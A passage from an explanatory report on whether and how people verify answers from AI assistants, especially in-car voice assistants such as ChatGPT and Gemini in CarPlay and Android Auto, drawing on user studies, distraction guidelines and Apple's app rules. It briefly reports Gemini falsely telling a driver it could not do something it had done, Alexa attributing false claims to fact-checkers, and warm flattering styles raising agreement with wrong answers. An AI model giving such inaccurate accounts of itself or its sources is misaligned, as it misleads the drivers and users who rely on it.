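It also assumes that the check always finds an error and never casts doubt on a right answer. Suppose the check catches only half of the errors and wrongly contradicts 5 percent of right answers, each time sending the driver to another station 20 minutes out of the way. On average, catching errors saves 45 seconds, but the false alarms add 54 seconds. The driver would be better off not checking, even if the check took no time.

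Finally, the rule counts only minutes. A check made while driving also takes attention from the road, which is a different kind of cost.

*PA-User* (2026) builds a more detailed version of this trade-off into simulated users. They weigh their trust in an item, the stakes and the effort they have left, and then accept the item, verify it or discard it. The stakes are set at 0.95 out of 1 for medicine and 0.85 for finance. If the stakes were zero for every subject, the simulated users would accept everything. The driver could also discard the answer and go to a station that is certain to be open. But a simulation can't show that real people decide this way.

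In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of language model users, 38 percent of participants said they always verified answers, and 51 percent said they did so selectively. A quarter said their checking depended on the likely consequences of an error. One participant reported checking more when an error would matter more, when the subject was less familiar, and when the answer seemed less logical. Others relied on whether an answer seemed strange, which misses wrong answers that sound plausible, such as "yes, it's open all night".

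### Who checks when it is easy

People may not check answers the way they say they do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to log the pages people visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help.

The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, with links to sources. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three, chosen at random for each person. Participants could send the chatbot further messages, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source.

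The researchers also gave the chatbot either a neutral or a warm style. The neutral version just answered the question. The warm version gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

The study's statistical models give these estimates for an average participant with the neutral chatbot, on a question of average difficulty, when the first answer they saw was wrong:

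| Chatbot's answer | Chose the chatbot's answer | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong | 44% | 23% |

When the chatbot was wrong, participants did no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, even though they could look anything up. They also rejected about 30 percent of its right answers, so overreliance and underreliance were both common.

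Participants differed sharply in how often they checked. Eighty-two visited ordinary web pages (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions. Some of them must have visited ordinary web pages for every question or for none. This may still be consistent with what they described, since all six questions were hard enough to justify a check.

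People were no more likely to visit an ordinary web page (p = 0.92) or use another AI source (p = 0.59) when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found that users didn't check wrong answers significantly more than right ones in its basic condition, where the language model's answers included no indication of uncertainty.

Yazan's participants were more likely to visit ordinary web pages when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but they didn't judge this well enough to direct their checks towards the wrong answers. Trust in chatbots had a larger effect. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, though more likely to send the same chatbot another message.

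People who were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, though they did not check its answers significantly more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

Only about 1 percent of the ordinary pages people visited, roughly 20 of some 2,000, were the chatbot's own links. Those who checked nearly always found pages on their own, perhaps because the search button was so close. A spoken answer without links may therefore reduce checking less than one would expect, but only if the listener is free to search.

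Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). For someone with a 40 percent chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot, that would mean about a 58 percent chance with the warm one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when it is misleading. But warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Because the two effects are so similar, warmth may simply make people agree more. It had no significant effect on checking or on how often people chose the right answer, and only seven participants mentioned it.

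These participants probably checked more than people usually do. They had agreed to install an extension that tracked their browsing, the task encouraged them to check, and the researchers paid them for their time. Some checks could be missing from the logs, though, such as a search in a separate browser.

### What people type back

Records of ordinary conversations avoid the artificial setting. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from a collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another of chats that users had agreed to contribute.

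In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7 percent of these. They asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer, for example by offering a correction. In the rest, they carried on without doing either.

A language model sorted the replies into these categories. One person reviewed 200 replies that it had labelled as requests for support and agreed with 89 percent of the labels, then reviewed 200 that it had labelled as disputes and agreed with 92 percent. The review did not measure how many such replies the model had missed.

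Conversations varied widely around this average, much as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned about 70 percent of answers or more. These conversations were more common when the first message asked for technical help or information than when it asked for help with writing. Features of the answer, such as hedges and links, poorly predicted what the user would do next. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted it slightly better, though still not well.

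Even text answers often gave users few links to follow. About 32 percent mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent included a web address. Some of the gap may come from links that the collections didn't preserve, and from the word-matching method, which sometimes counted other language as a mention of an authority.

The 28.7 percent figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often people check. The records contain no clicks on sources or visits to other websites, so a user who looked up the answer elsewhere, found it was right and continued the conversation would count as accepting it without question. A user who typed "Are you sure?" would count as checking, although that only sends the question back to the same system.

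They also don't show whether the answers were right, so they can't be used to measure overreliance. The analysis leaves out any answer that gets no reply, so it would miss a driver who hears "yes, it's open all night" and sets off without another word.

### Whether a check finds the error

Visiting more ordinary web pages did not make Yazan's participants more accurate (p = 0.66). This was partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. On the plant biodiversity question, the chatbot answered Venezuela when the right answer was Colombia. A Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela higher, so someone who checked there would have found support for the mistake. Yazan and colleagues suggest that many people stopped checking once a single source agreed with the chatbot.

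People who more often consulted other AI sources got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues recommend this as a way to check. But in their analysis, individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than usual. People who tend to consult several AI systems may just be better at such tasks.

In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong (2025) asked 15 people aged 22 to 27, with backgrounds in fields such as computer science, to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease. The participants first relied on what they knew, then judged the same answers again with ten Google results beside each one. ChatGPT, running on the now very old GPT-3.5, had answered 28 questions correctly and two wrongly.

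| Average per person | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 28 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Wrong answers not accepted, of 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Time per question | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

The search results helped people accept right answers but seemed to make them worse at rejecting wrong ones. The second effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052) and comes from only two questions. One wrong answer was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results mentioned tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease but didn't make the distinction clear.

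The study counted "I'm not sure" as rejecting an answer, which makes people look better at spotting errors than they were. Without search results, 15 people each judged the same two wrong answers, and the study counted half of their 30 verdicts as rejections. In only three of those did someone say outright that ChatGPT was wrong. The paper's introduction says participants identified about 70 percent of the incorrect responses, but in its results, 70 percent is the share of correct answers that people accepted.

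Checking added about 22 minutes per person over the 30 questions and led to an average of 1.6 more correct judgements each, or one for every 13 or 14 minutes. That much time would be worthwhile for a decision about treatment, but not for settling a bet.

People who clicked on more links rejected more of the wrong answers (r = 0.63), so a thorough check may work better than a glance at the results. Another possible explanation is that more sceptical participants clicked on more links. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading online news articles.

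The driver's question should be easier to settle than any of these, because the station's operator knows when it is open. Calling the operator is a much better check than reading several web pages that may all have copied the same outdated hours.

### Rejecting right answers

Rejecting an answer without checking it can waste more time than accepting it. Suppose again that the answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, and that avoiding the station adds 20 minutes to the drive. Since the station is probably open, a driver who rejects the answer loses 18 minutes on average, compared with 1.5 minutes for one who accepts it. With these numbers, rejecting the answer unchecked makes sense only if the answer has at least a 57 percent chance of being wrong.

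In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. When asked how they had decided, 31 people said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them by default. Exactly half of the chatbot's answers were right, but one of those who distrusted chatbots wrote that the answers "were mostly wrong".

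Yazan and colleagues also count checking every answer and preferring web results as underreliance. This stretches the term, because someone who checks a right answer and then accepts it has not rejected it. Constant checking can still waste time. If the assistant is wrong about opening hours 1 percent of the time, and each error wastes 15 minutes, a 20-second search before every trip prevents an average of 9 seconds of wasted time, less than half the time the search takes.

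The older experiments also show how much people can lose by ignoring good advice. The aid in Skitka's simulator failed 12 times but still raised the students' overall scores. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed 49 percent of unsafe prescriptions without alerts and 8 percent with correct ones. A student who had learned to dismiss all alerts would have lost that benefit.

### Checking after a spoken answer

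The experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Huang and Hong used written answers, and Biswas and Lin analysed written records of conversations. These studies don't show how often people check what a voice assistant tells them.

In the experiments by Anderl and colleagues and by Cohn and colleagues, people who heard an answer were not noticeably less likely to check it, or to say that they would, than people who read it. But the participants took part online, with a browser already open, so checking took about the same effort either way.

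Checking an answer in a kitchen or a car may mean drying one's hands or finding somewhere to stop, and researchers would have to record these checks where they happen. Mahmood and colleagues placed recorders beside smart speakers in older adults' homes. The recorders could capture a repeated question to Alexa, but would miss a search on a phone, or a call to the pharmacy made more than ten seconds later.

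## What a driver can see, do and verify

Whether a driver can check a spoken answer depends partly on what the car's screen shows. By late 2026, some assistants based on language models ran on a phone and used the dashboard through CarPlay or Android Auto (Google's system for Android phones). Others were part of the car's own software.

### What the assistants show

ChatGPT arrived in CarPlay in April 2026. Gemini followed on 11 November, when Google announced it in *Talk it through with Gemini, now on Apple CarPlay* (Daryanani, 2026). *Google brings the standalone Gemini app and Gemini Live to Apple CarPlay* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that drivers could already open Claude, Grok and Copilot there by then, and use Gemini inside Google Maps.

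Apple also has its own assistant in CarPlay, the new Siri AI, which Velasco tried in June (*I just tried Siri AI in the iOS 27 CarPlay beta*, 2026). Siri is easier to reach than its rivals because a driver can call it by voice or with a button in the car. The other assistants have no wake word (MacRumors, *iOS 26.4 Brings CarPlay Support for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini*), so the driver has to open them on the screen.

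Carmakers have been adding AI assistants to their cars. Google began putting Gemini into cars that run its software on 30 April 2026, starting with English speakers in the US (Agnihotri, 2026, *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*). Polestar began its rollout the same day, and General Motors had already started. General Motors is also building its own assistant, according to Carscoops' *GM Just Launched Google's Gemini In Its Cars* (2026). Ben-Gedalyahu (2026), in a Hebrew guide for drivers in *Globes*, lists Grok in Teslas, Gemini in Renaults and Alexa in BMWs.

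The table compares four of these products. The details come mainly from OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay*, Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car* and the articles by Oberoi and Agnihotri. The description of Gemini's CarPlay screen comes from a picture in GadgetBond's *Google brings Gemini Live to Apple CarPlay* (2026).

| Assistant | On the car's screen | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in CarPlay | Recent chats, then a status such as "Listening" | No maps, vehicle information or live location |
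| Gemini in CarPlay | A logo and a status such as "Gemini is connecting..." | Gmail and Calendar, but no control of the car or other apps |
| Gemini in Android Auto | A card with conversation controls, over the map | Places, navigation, calls, messages and music |
| Gemini in cars with Google software | A Gemini Live button | Owner's manual, battery level and Google Maps |

None of these descriptions includes the text of an answer. Android Auto may come closest to showing drivers something they could check. A picture in Google's *Gemini is here for Android Auto* has a transcription of the driver's question to the left of the Gemini card. If drivers see this transcription while driving, they could see at a glance that the assistant heard "Norton" instead of "Morton". But the picture is promotional, and the transcription may be there only to explain the scene.

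The last column of the table matters for the driver looking for a charging station. ChatGPT doesn't have the car's location, so the driver has to name the station, and speech recognisers often get names wrong. Gemini in a car with Google software can look up the battery level and nearby chargers without the driver naming one. It can still give the wrong closing time if the Google Maps listing is out of date.

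### Why Apple keeps answers off the screen

Apple opened CarPlay to other companies' chatbots with iOS 26.4, and its developer guide calls them "voice-based conversational apps". The main requirement, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 adds a new category of CarPlay apps* (2026), is that they "must have a primary modality of voice upon launch", meaning they have to open ready for speech. iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini* quotes another, that developers should design for voice and, for example, "don't show text or imagery in response to queries". According to AppleInsider, Apple reviews apps before allowing them into the category and limits each one to three levels of screens.

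Apple's restrictions still allow some text. In Apple's *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), a talk for developers, an engineer describes a voice screen with an optional prompt, an animated icon and up to two buttons for actions such as making a phone call. iDrop News reports that apps can also list nearby places beside a small map. In *Clarification and disambiguation in voice-only mode*, a developer asked how an assistant should handle an ambiguous request, and an Apple engineer replied that the app could show text for situations defined in advance. An app could therefore probably show "Morton" and "Norton" for the driver to choose from, but it couldn't display its answer about the opening hours with links to the sources.

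Apple also doesn't want apps to send drivers to their phones. When a developer asked in *Entitlement review and monetization* about features that need a subscription, Apple replied that CarPlay apps shouldn't require people to handle their iPhones, or tell them to unlock a feature by picking up the phone while driving. The reply was about payments, but the same reasoning would rule out an assistant that told the driver to open a link on the phone.

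These rules apply to apps from other companies, so they don't determine what Siri AI may show. But Apple's general advice for everything in CarPlay is that information on the screen should be minimal and require little decision making. Comparing three web pages about a station's opening hours would require a lot of decision making.

### Limits on looking away

The US guidelines on driver distraction show the reasoning behind such rules most clearly. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the carmakers' trade association both say that a single glance away from the road should last no more than two seconds. They also limit the total time that a task may take the driver's eyes off the road, to 12 seconds in NHTSA's guidelines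 and 20 in the association's.

The two-second limit is based on recordings of everyday driving, in which looking away from the road or handling a device was strongly associated with crashes and near-crashes. A car at 110 km/h travels about 61 metres in two seconds. Even two seconds may be too long. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 vehicles in which glances of 1.7 seconds or longer significantly increased the risk of an accident. The limits on total time have weaker support because, as Monk and colleagues note, research has not directly linked total time to a higher risk of crashing.

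NHTSA wrote its guidelines for screens and buttons. In 2010 it planned a later set for voice systems, but it had not published one when Monk and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2026. Researchers therefore also apply the glance limits to voice assistants.

At four words a second, which is about normal for silent reading, a driver would need about 20 seconds to read a written answer of 50 words and three search results of ten words each. That is ten two-second glances, well over NHTSA's total limit, and Apple's rule prevents it.

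An on-screen answer such as "Morton: closes 22:00" would take less than a second to read, so the glance limits would allow it, but Apple's rule, as quoted, would not. The stricter rule may be preferable because it is easier to enforce than a word limit, and because a driver who finds a short answer on the screen may keep looking for more. However, it deprives the driver of the links, the other search results and even a brief written answer that could have exposed a mistake.

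### Talking to an assistant at the wheel

A spoken answer lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, but listening and talking also take attention. Monk and colleagues measured this on public roads in Maryland, using Gemini Live in Android Auto. They recruited 32 drivers, aiming for 24 usable participants. Each driver wore eye-tracking glasses and a device on the collarbone that buzzed every three to five seconds. Drivers had to press a switch on one finger at each buzz. Missed buzzes and slow presses are signs that the driver's mind is busy.

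The drivers followed a map on the screen throughout, and for part of the route they also did one of four other tasks. In the hardest task, they judged whether sums such as "6/3 + 1 = 3" were true while memorising a list of words.

| Task | Buzzes missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 5 min |
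| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 1.5 min |
| One question to Gemini | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 35 s |
| Longer talk with Gemini | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 2 min |
| Sums and word lists | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 5 to 6 min |

Drivers missed about one and a half times as many buzzes when talking to Gemini as when only following the map. Phone calls had almost the same effect. In the longer conversations, drivers also took about a tenth of a second longer to respond (0.99 seconds against 0.89). A car travels about two metres in that time at 45 miles an hour, the highest speed limit on the route. This distance only gives a sense of scale, because the drivers were responding by pressing a switch rather than braking.

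Average glance times were all far below two seconds, and Monk and colleagues conclude that assistants like Gemini Live are about as demanding as hands-free calls. They found no sign that the load grew during a conversation, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes.

Factual questions are usually single questions. These took drivers' eyes off the road for only 5.6 seconds in total, but that was about 16 percent of a 35-second exchange, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the time when drivers only followed the map. Between glances at the screen, drivers asking a single question looked at the road for an average of 3.9 seconds. In every other task, the average was more than six seconds, which earlier research found was long enough to regain a full sense of the traffic. Some of the glances probably came from opening Gemini Live, which took two taps.

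Google paid for the study, helped to plan it and was involved in the decision to publish, and two of the five authors work there. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that the buzzer test separates very easy tasks from very hard ones but is poor at detecting moderate differences. Google's Gemini could therefore be somewhat more demanding than a phone call without the test showing it. The route also avoided motorways and heavy traffic.

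It is less clear whether this mental load causes crashes. Monk and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which talking to a passenger or on the phone moderately slowed drivers' reactions to hazards. But in large studies of everyday driving, drivers did not crash more often while talking. One explanation is that they slow down, leave more space or pause the conversation when the road gets difficult.

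Conversation may even help some drivers. Bond and colleagues put 40 people, with an average age of 24, in a driving simulator for three drives of about 15 minutes. The participants drove once with no assistant, once with an assistant that only played set remarks, and once with a ChatGPT-based assistant they could talk to. With the ChatGPT assistant, they accelerated and braked more evenly and held a steadier lane position. Bond and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a spoken task improved lane keeping at the end of a long, tiring drive.

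The simulator results are weaker evidence about factual questions because participants didn't have to ask the assistant anything and the scenarios had no turns. After each hazard, such as a child stepping into the road, a human operator played a sympathetic remark in the assistant's voice.

### Judging an answer while driving

None of this research shows how well drivers judge the accuracy of what they hear. No published study seems to have given people false answers while they drove and counted how many they noticed. In the road study, drivers tended to agree strongly that Gemini's answers were useful and easy to follow, but the researchers did not report whether the answers were right. In the simulator study, drivers trusted the ChatGPT assistant more than the one with scripted remarks, but the researchers did not report a measure of its accuracy.

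The sums in the road study came closest to fact-checking, because drivers had to decide whether spoken statements were true. The published results show how this affected the drivers' responses to the buzzer, but not how many sums they judged correctly. Comparing that number with the same drivers' score when parked would have given a useful first estimate of how driving affects fact-checking.

The claim that driving makes people worse at spotting wrong answers is therefore only an inference, but a reasonable one. In Geipel and Keysar's riddle experiment, listeners did worse than readers even with nothing else to do, and drivers have less attention to spare. The studies of everyday driving suggest that drivers cope with a difficult junction by paying less attention to the conversation, so they may miss part of an answer. For example, a driver watching a lorry pull out might hear "open all night"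 and miss "except Sundays".

There is also evidence against a large effect. Lyell and colleagues found that interruptions made no significant difference to the medical students they tested. But most of the students were already missing the computer's errors, so their performance may have had little room to get worse.

The effect probably also depends on the answer. Distraction should do the most harm when an answer contains a condition or contradicts itself. It should matter less when the answer is a plain "yes, it's open all night", because that gives the driver little to judge even on an empty street.

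### What a wrong answer can do

A wrong answer about a car's brakes can do far more harm than one about a film. The table sorts drivers' common questions by the harm an error could do and gives a better source for each.

| Question about | Possible result of an error | A better source |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Repeating a mistake to someone else | A search after the journey |
| Routes and opening hours | A detour or an empty battery | The operator, by phone |
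| Road law | A fine or a crash | Road signs, or official rules before the trip |
| Health | Late treatment, or driving when unfit | A pharmacist, doctor or emergency line |
| The car's warnings and functions | A breakdown or a crash | The owner's manual, once parked |

Google warns on its help page that Gemini in Android Auto can present inaccurate information as fact, and that drivers shouldn't rely on it for critical information or safety-related matters. On the same page, Google suggests asking it to find "a supercharger near a sushi restaurant that's open now", which is nearly the same as our driver's question. The answer hardly matters with the battery at 60 percent but is critical information at 5 percent, even though the question is worded the same. To apply Google's warning, a driver therefore has to consider what would happen if the answer were wrong, as well as the topic.

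With questions about road law, the general answer is often right but doesn't fit the driver's case. In Britain, for example, the motorway speed limit is 70 miles an hour for a car but 60 for a car towing a caravan. An assistant that doesn't know about the caravan could answer 70, and nothing in the answer would sound odd.

For health questions and warning lights, the driver often doesn't need to judge the answer. If a red light comes on or the driver feels faint, the safe course is to stop as soon as conditions allow, whatever the assistant says. The answer is dangerous mainly when it is reassuring. "That light is normal, you can keep driving" should carry much less weight than "pull over", because acting on it does far more harm if it is wrong.

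The assistants also differ in the vehicle information they can access. According to Agnihotri, Gemini in cars with Google software draws its answers about the vehicle from the manufacturer's manual, though the detail varies by brand and model. ChatGPT in CarPlay has no access to vehicle information, so it relies on the driver's description of, for example, an orange warning light. Access to the manual should reduce errors, but a model can still paraphrase it badly. The risk is greatest for questions about functions that control the car, such as whether a driver-assistance system will stop for a stationary vehicle.

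### Reports of wrong answers in cars

The available reports of in-car errors are mostly complaints. *Android Auto Users Aren't Happy With Gemini* (Wanjala, 2026) collects some from online forums, including several about plainly wrong answers. One driver asked Gemini to text his estimated arrival time to his wife, and it did. The next day, it told him that this was impossible. A driver who believed that false answer would stop using a feature that works.

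Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini AI rollout to cars with Google built-in* (2026) also mentions users who find the Android Auto version too talkative and often wrong. Users who have problems are more likely to post than those who don't, so we can't estimate an error rate from these reports. They also don't show that the car made the answers worse, since the same assistant makes mistakes on a phone.

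Some failures are obvious because a driver won't mistake silence for an answer. In a hands-on test for Android Authority, Gemini Live opened on one phone but didn't register any speech. In the study by Monk and colleagues, poor phone reception sometimes cut off the conversation until the experimenter reset the system. But losing the connection on a rural road also removes the easiest way to check what the assistant said earlier.

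### Checking without stopping

The best time to check an answer is before setting off, when a search takes seconds and doesn't distract from driving. The new apps make this easier because a conversation can move from the phone to the car. Oberoi describes starting one with Gemini at home and continuing it in the car, and OpenAI's help page describes resuming a recent chat in the same way. A driver could ask about the charging station at home, check the operator's website, and then continue the conversation about the route in the car.

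Once the car is moving, a driver can learn more by asking a different question than by repeating the first one. Asking "Which station did you look up, and in which town?" could reveal that the assistant confused Morton with Norton. Asking "What time do the chargers close?" makes the assistant give a time that the driver can compare with the earlier "yes". If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, that is only weak evidence that they are right.

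Each extra question also takes attention away from driving. Research cited by Monk and colleagues suggests that speaking interferes with driving more than listening does. One well-chosen follow-up is therefore better than a long series of questions, and it can wait for a quiet stretch of road.

A driver can also ask for the source. The operator's website is better evidence for a closing time than a travel blog, but the driver can't open either and has to trust the assistant's account of what the page contains.

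A driver can also ask a second assistant. In CarPlay, Siri is the most practical choice because the driver doesn't have to find and open another app. But two assistants can give the same wrong answer if both rely on the same listing, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Phoning the station's operator is a better check than any of these, if somebody answers, because that person can find out whether the chargers are on. In the road study, a hands-free call was about as demanding as talking to Gemini, and the large studies of everyday driving did not link such calls to more crashes.

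Gemini in Android Auto can place the call, but ChatGPT in CarPlay can't control other apps, so the driver would have to ask Siri. Apple lets developers put a button for phoning a place on the voice screen, and mentions this use in its talk. A button marked "Call Morton station" would make checking much easier without putting the answer on the display. It would also show the driver which station the answer referred to.

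A passenger can do what the driver can't, such as open the links, compare two pages and read out the closing time. According to the review that Monk and colleagues cite, talking to a passenger slows a driver's reactions about as much as a phone call does. But a passenger who checks silently and speaks only to report the result will take up very little of the driver's attention.

If nobody else is in the car, the driver can stop somewhere safe to check the answer, which is worth the time when the battery is nearly empty. In cars that support it, iOS 27 lets people watch videos on the dashboard while parked, so the system can already detect when video is acceptable. Apple could allow the assistant's last answer and its links to appear under the same conditions, although the rule quoted by iDrop News makes no exception for parked cars.

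### Reading the conversation afterwards

Some in-car assistants leave a written record on the phone. ChatGPT keeps its voice conversations, and CarPlay lists recent chats. *Google Brings Gemini Live to Apple CarPlay* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Gemini's CarPlay conversations also appear on the iPhone. Google's announcement for cars that run its own software doesn't mention saved conversations.

A record is more useful if it includes links to sources. OpenAI's help page for CarPlay doesn't mention any, and neither does Oberoi's description of Gemini's synced chats, so drivers may not find sources in the record. They can ask for them by text once they have parked, but the assistant may run a new search and return pages it didn't use for the original answer.

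Reading the conversation later works well for facts that the driver will use after the journey, such as the history of a town or the side effects of a medicine they will start the next day. The driver can see the exact wording and look up anything that seems doubtful. Reading later doesn't help when the driver has to act on an answer straight away.

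## Naming sources and reading evidence aloud

One remedy for overreliance is to have the assistant say where its answer came from. On a page, links do this. A reader can open and compare them, and see at a glance how many there are and whether an answer about a charging station links to the operator or to a travel blog. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search tools with 712 queries about politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer, Copilot 8.4, Perplexity 7.9 and Gemini 7.3. Fifteen website names are too many to read aloud, so a spoken answer has room for one or two.

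A voice assistant can tell a driver more or less about its source. If it says "According to the operator, yes," it names an authority. If it says "The operator's website says the chargers are available 24 hours a day," it also quotes the evidence, so the driver can judge whether that evidence answers the question. A link lets the driver inspect the page itself. Inspecting the page matters because, as Biswas and Lin point out, the same assistant can make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence.

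### When Alexa named its sources

Voice assistants have had trouble with sources since long before language models. In *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021) asked Alexa about topics that were trending on Google. They argue that the quality of an answer matters more on Alexa than in a web search, because Alexa gives users only one answer. Their earlier study found problems with where Alexa's answers came from and how credible the sources were.

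By 2024, Alexa was naming a website in at least some of its answers, but this could make a wrong answer sound more credible. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked it whether the US Food and Drug Administration had said there was no scientific evidence that mpox exists. Alexa said that it had, and cited the website of the Australian Associated Press, whose fact-checkers had published an article debunking the claim. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) lists four more false claims that Alexa attributed to the organisations that had debunked them.

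Amazon explained that its software had taken the statements out of context, and it fixed the errors that Full Fact reported. Many of Full Fact's other questions raised no problems, so the investigation doesn't show how common the errors were. But a listener who recognised the name of a respected news agency would have had more reason to believe the false claim, and couldn't have told by listening that the article said the opposite.

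Since then, Amazon has licensed news for Alexa+. Assistants that search the web usually have links that support what they say, but the links don't reach the listener.

### Evidence by ear and on screen

The most useful experiment on spoken evidence comes from *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020). It used a much older kind of system, which searched Wikipedia and copied a short answer from the passage it found. The researchers took questions that people had typed into Google, choosing them so that the system got exactly half wrong.

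Each participant judged 40 answers, accepting or rejecting each one without looking anything up. The experiment had seven versions, with 75 people in each. Some people heard only the answer, and others also heard how confident the system was, as a percentage. The remaining versions added evidence and the title of the Wikipedia article it came from. The evidence was the sentence containing the answer, the whole passage around it, or the researchers' one-sentence summary of that passage.

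The table shows error detection, the share of answers that people judged correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| What came with the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Stated confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence and a written summary | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Confidence and one evidence sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a long passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

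A single sentence of evidence worked about as well for listeners as for readers. The long passage was the best form of evidence for readers, but listeners did significantly worse with it than with one sentence, and no better than with the confidence figure alone (p = 0.9). The passage took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, compared with about 15 for the sentence. Nearly 65 percent of listeners found the answers with long passages too long, while more than 85 percent of readers thought the same text was the right length.

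The written summaries took no longer to hear than the single sentences but contained more information, and they were not significantly better than stated confidence alone (p = 0.4). González and colleagues suggest that dense speech, like long speech, strains a listener's memory. This is a concern for voice assistants because language models are very good at writing dense summaries.

At least 80 percent of participants said the responses were helpful in every version that included confidence or evidence, even though some versions worked better than others. A company would therefore have learned very little about which version to choose by asking its users.

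Even with the best spoken version, people accepted 34 percent of the wrong answers. Given the overall score, this means they accepted about 85 percent of the right ones. The same calculation for stated confidence alone gives 40 percent of the wrong answers and about 76 percent of the right ones. The evidence sentence therefore increased acceptance of right answers slightly more than it reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

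These listeners heard a system that was wrong half the time. Suppose instead that an assistant gives wrong answers for ten of a hundred charging stations, and drivers accept and reject answers at the same rates. They would accept three or four of the ten wrong answers and reject about 13 of the 90 right ones, so most of the answers they rejected would be right. A driver who has doubts after hearing the evidence should therefore check the answer before giving up on the station.

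People in the experiment also had little at stake. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer, so they would make money on average by accepting any answer that was more likely right than wrong. Someone with a nearly empty battery has more to lose from a wrong answer and should be harder to convince.

Spoken evidence may work less well in today's assistants than it did in the experiment by González and colleagues. Their software copied its evidence word for word from a page, whereas a voice model may paraphrase it. They also removed questions beforehand where the answer was right but the evidence didn't justify it. Their results therefore show the effect of relevant, accurately quoted evidence, which real assistants don't always provide.

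### Evidence that sounds right

González and colleagues also looked at which answers fooled people. In one case, the question was who the patron saint of adoptive parents is. The system said it was 37 percent confident that the answer was Saint Anthony of Padua, and supported this with a sentence from his Wikipedia article describing him as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar, also known as Anthony of Lisbon.

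That evidence is about the right sort of person but doesn't mention adoptive parents. Evidence like this, which fits the topic but doesn't answer the question, accounted for 60 to 65 percent of people's mistakes, even though the stated confidence was low.

In another 30 to 35 percent of the mistakes, the evidence shared words with the question. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, for example, the system answered 30. Its evidence stated that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. The right answer, 15, was in that sentence, but people seem to have stopped at the phrase that matched the question.

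An assistant could make the same mistake when asked about the charging station. "Yes, it's open all night. The operator's website says the Morton site has 12 rapid chargers next to the supermarket" sounds well researched, but the second sentence is no evidence for the first. To notice this, the driver has to remember the question and check whether the second sentence answers it. The mistake would be even easier to miss if the website said "the supermarket is open 24 hours", because that repeats the word "open" but doesn't give the charging station's hours.

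People were mostly fooled by the same questions whatever kind of evidence they got. Changing the format may therefore help less than making sure the assistant's evidence answers the question.

### Citations in text chatbots

Most experiments on AI citations since then have used text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both, and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

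| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
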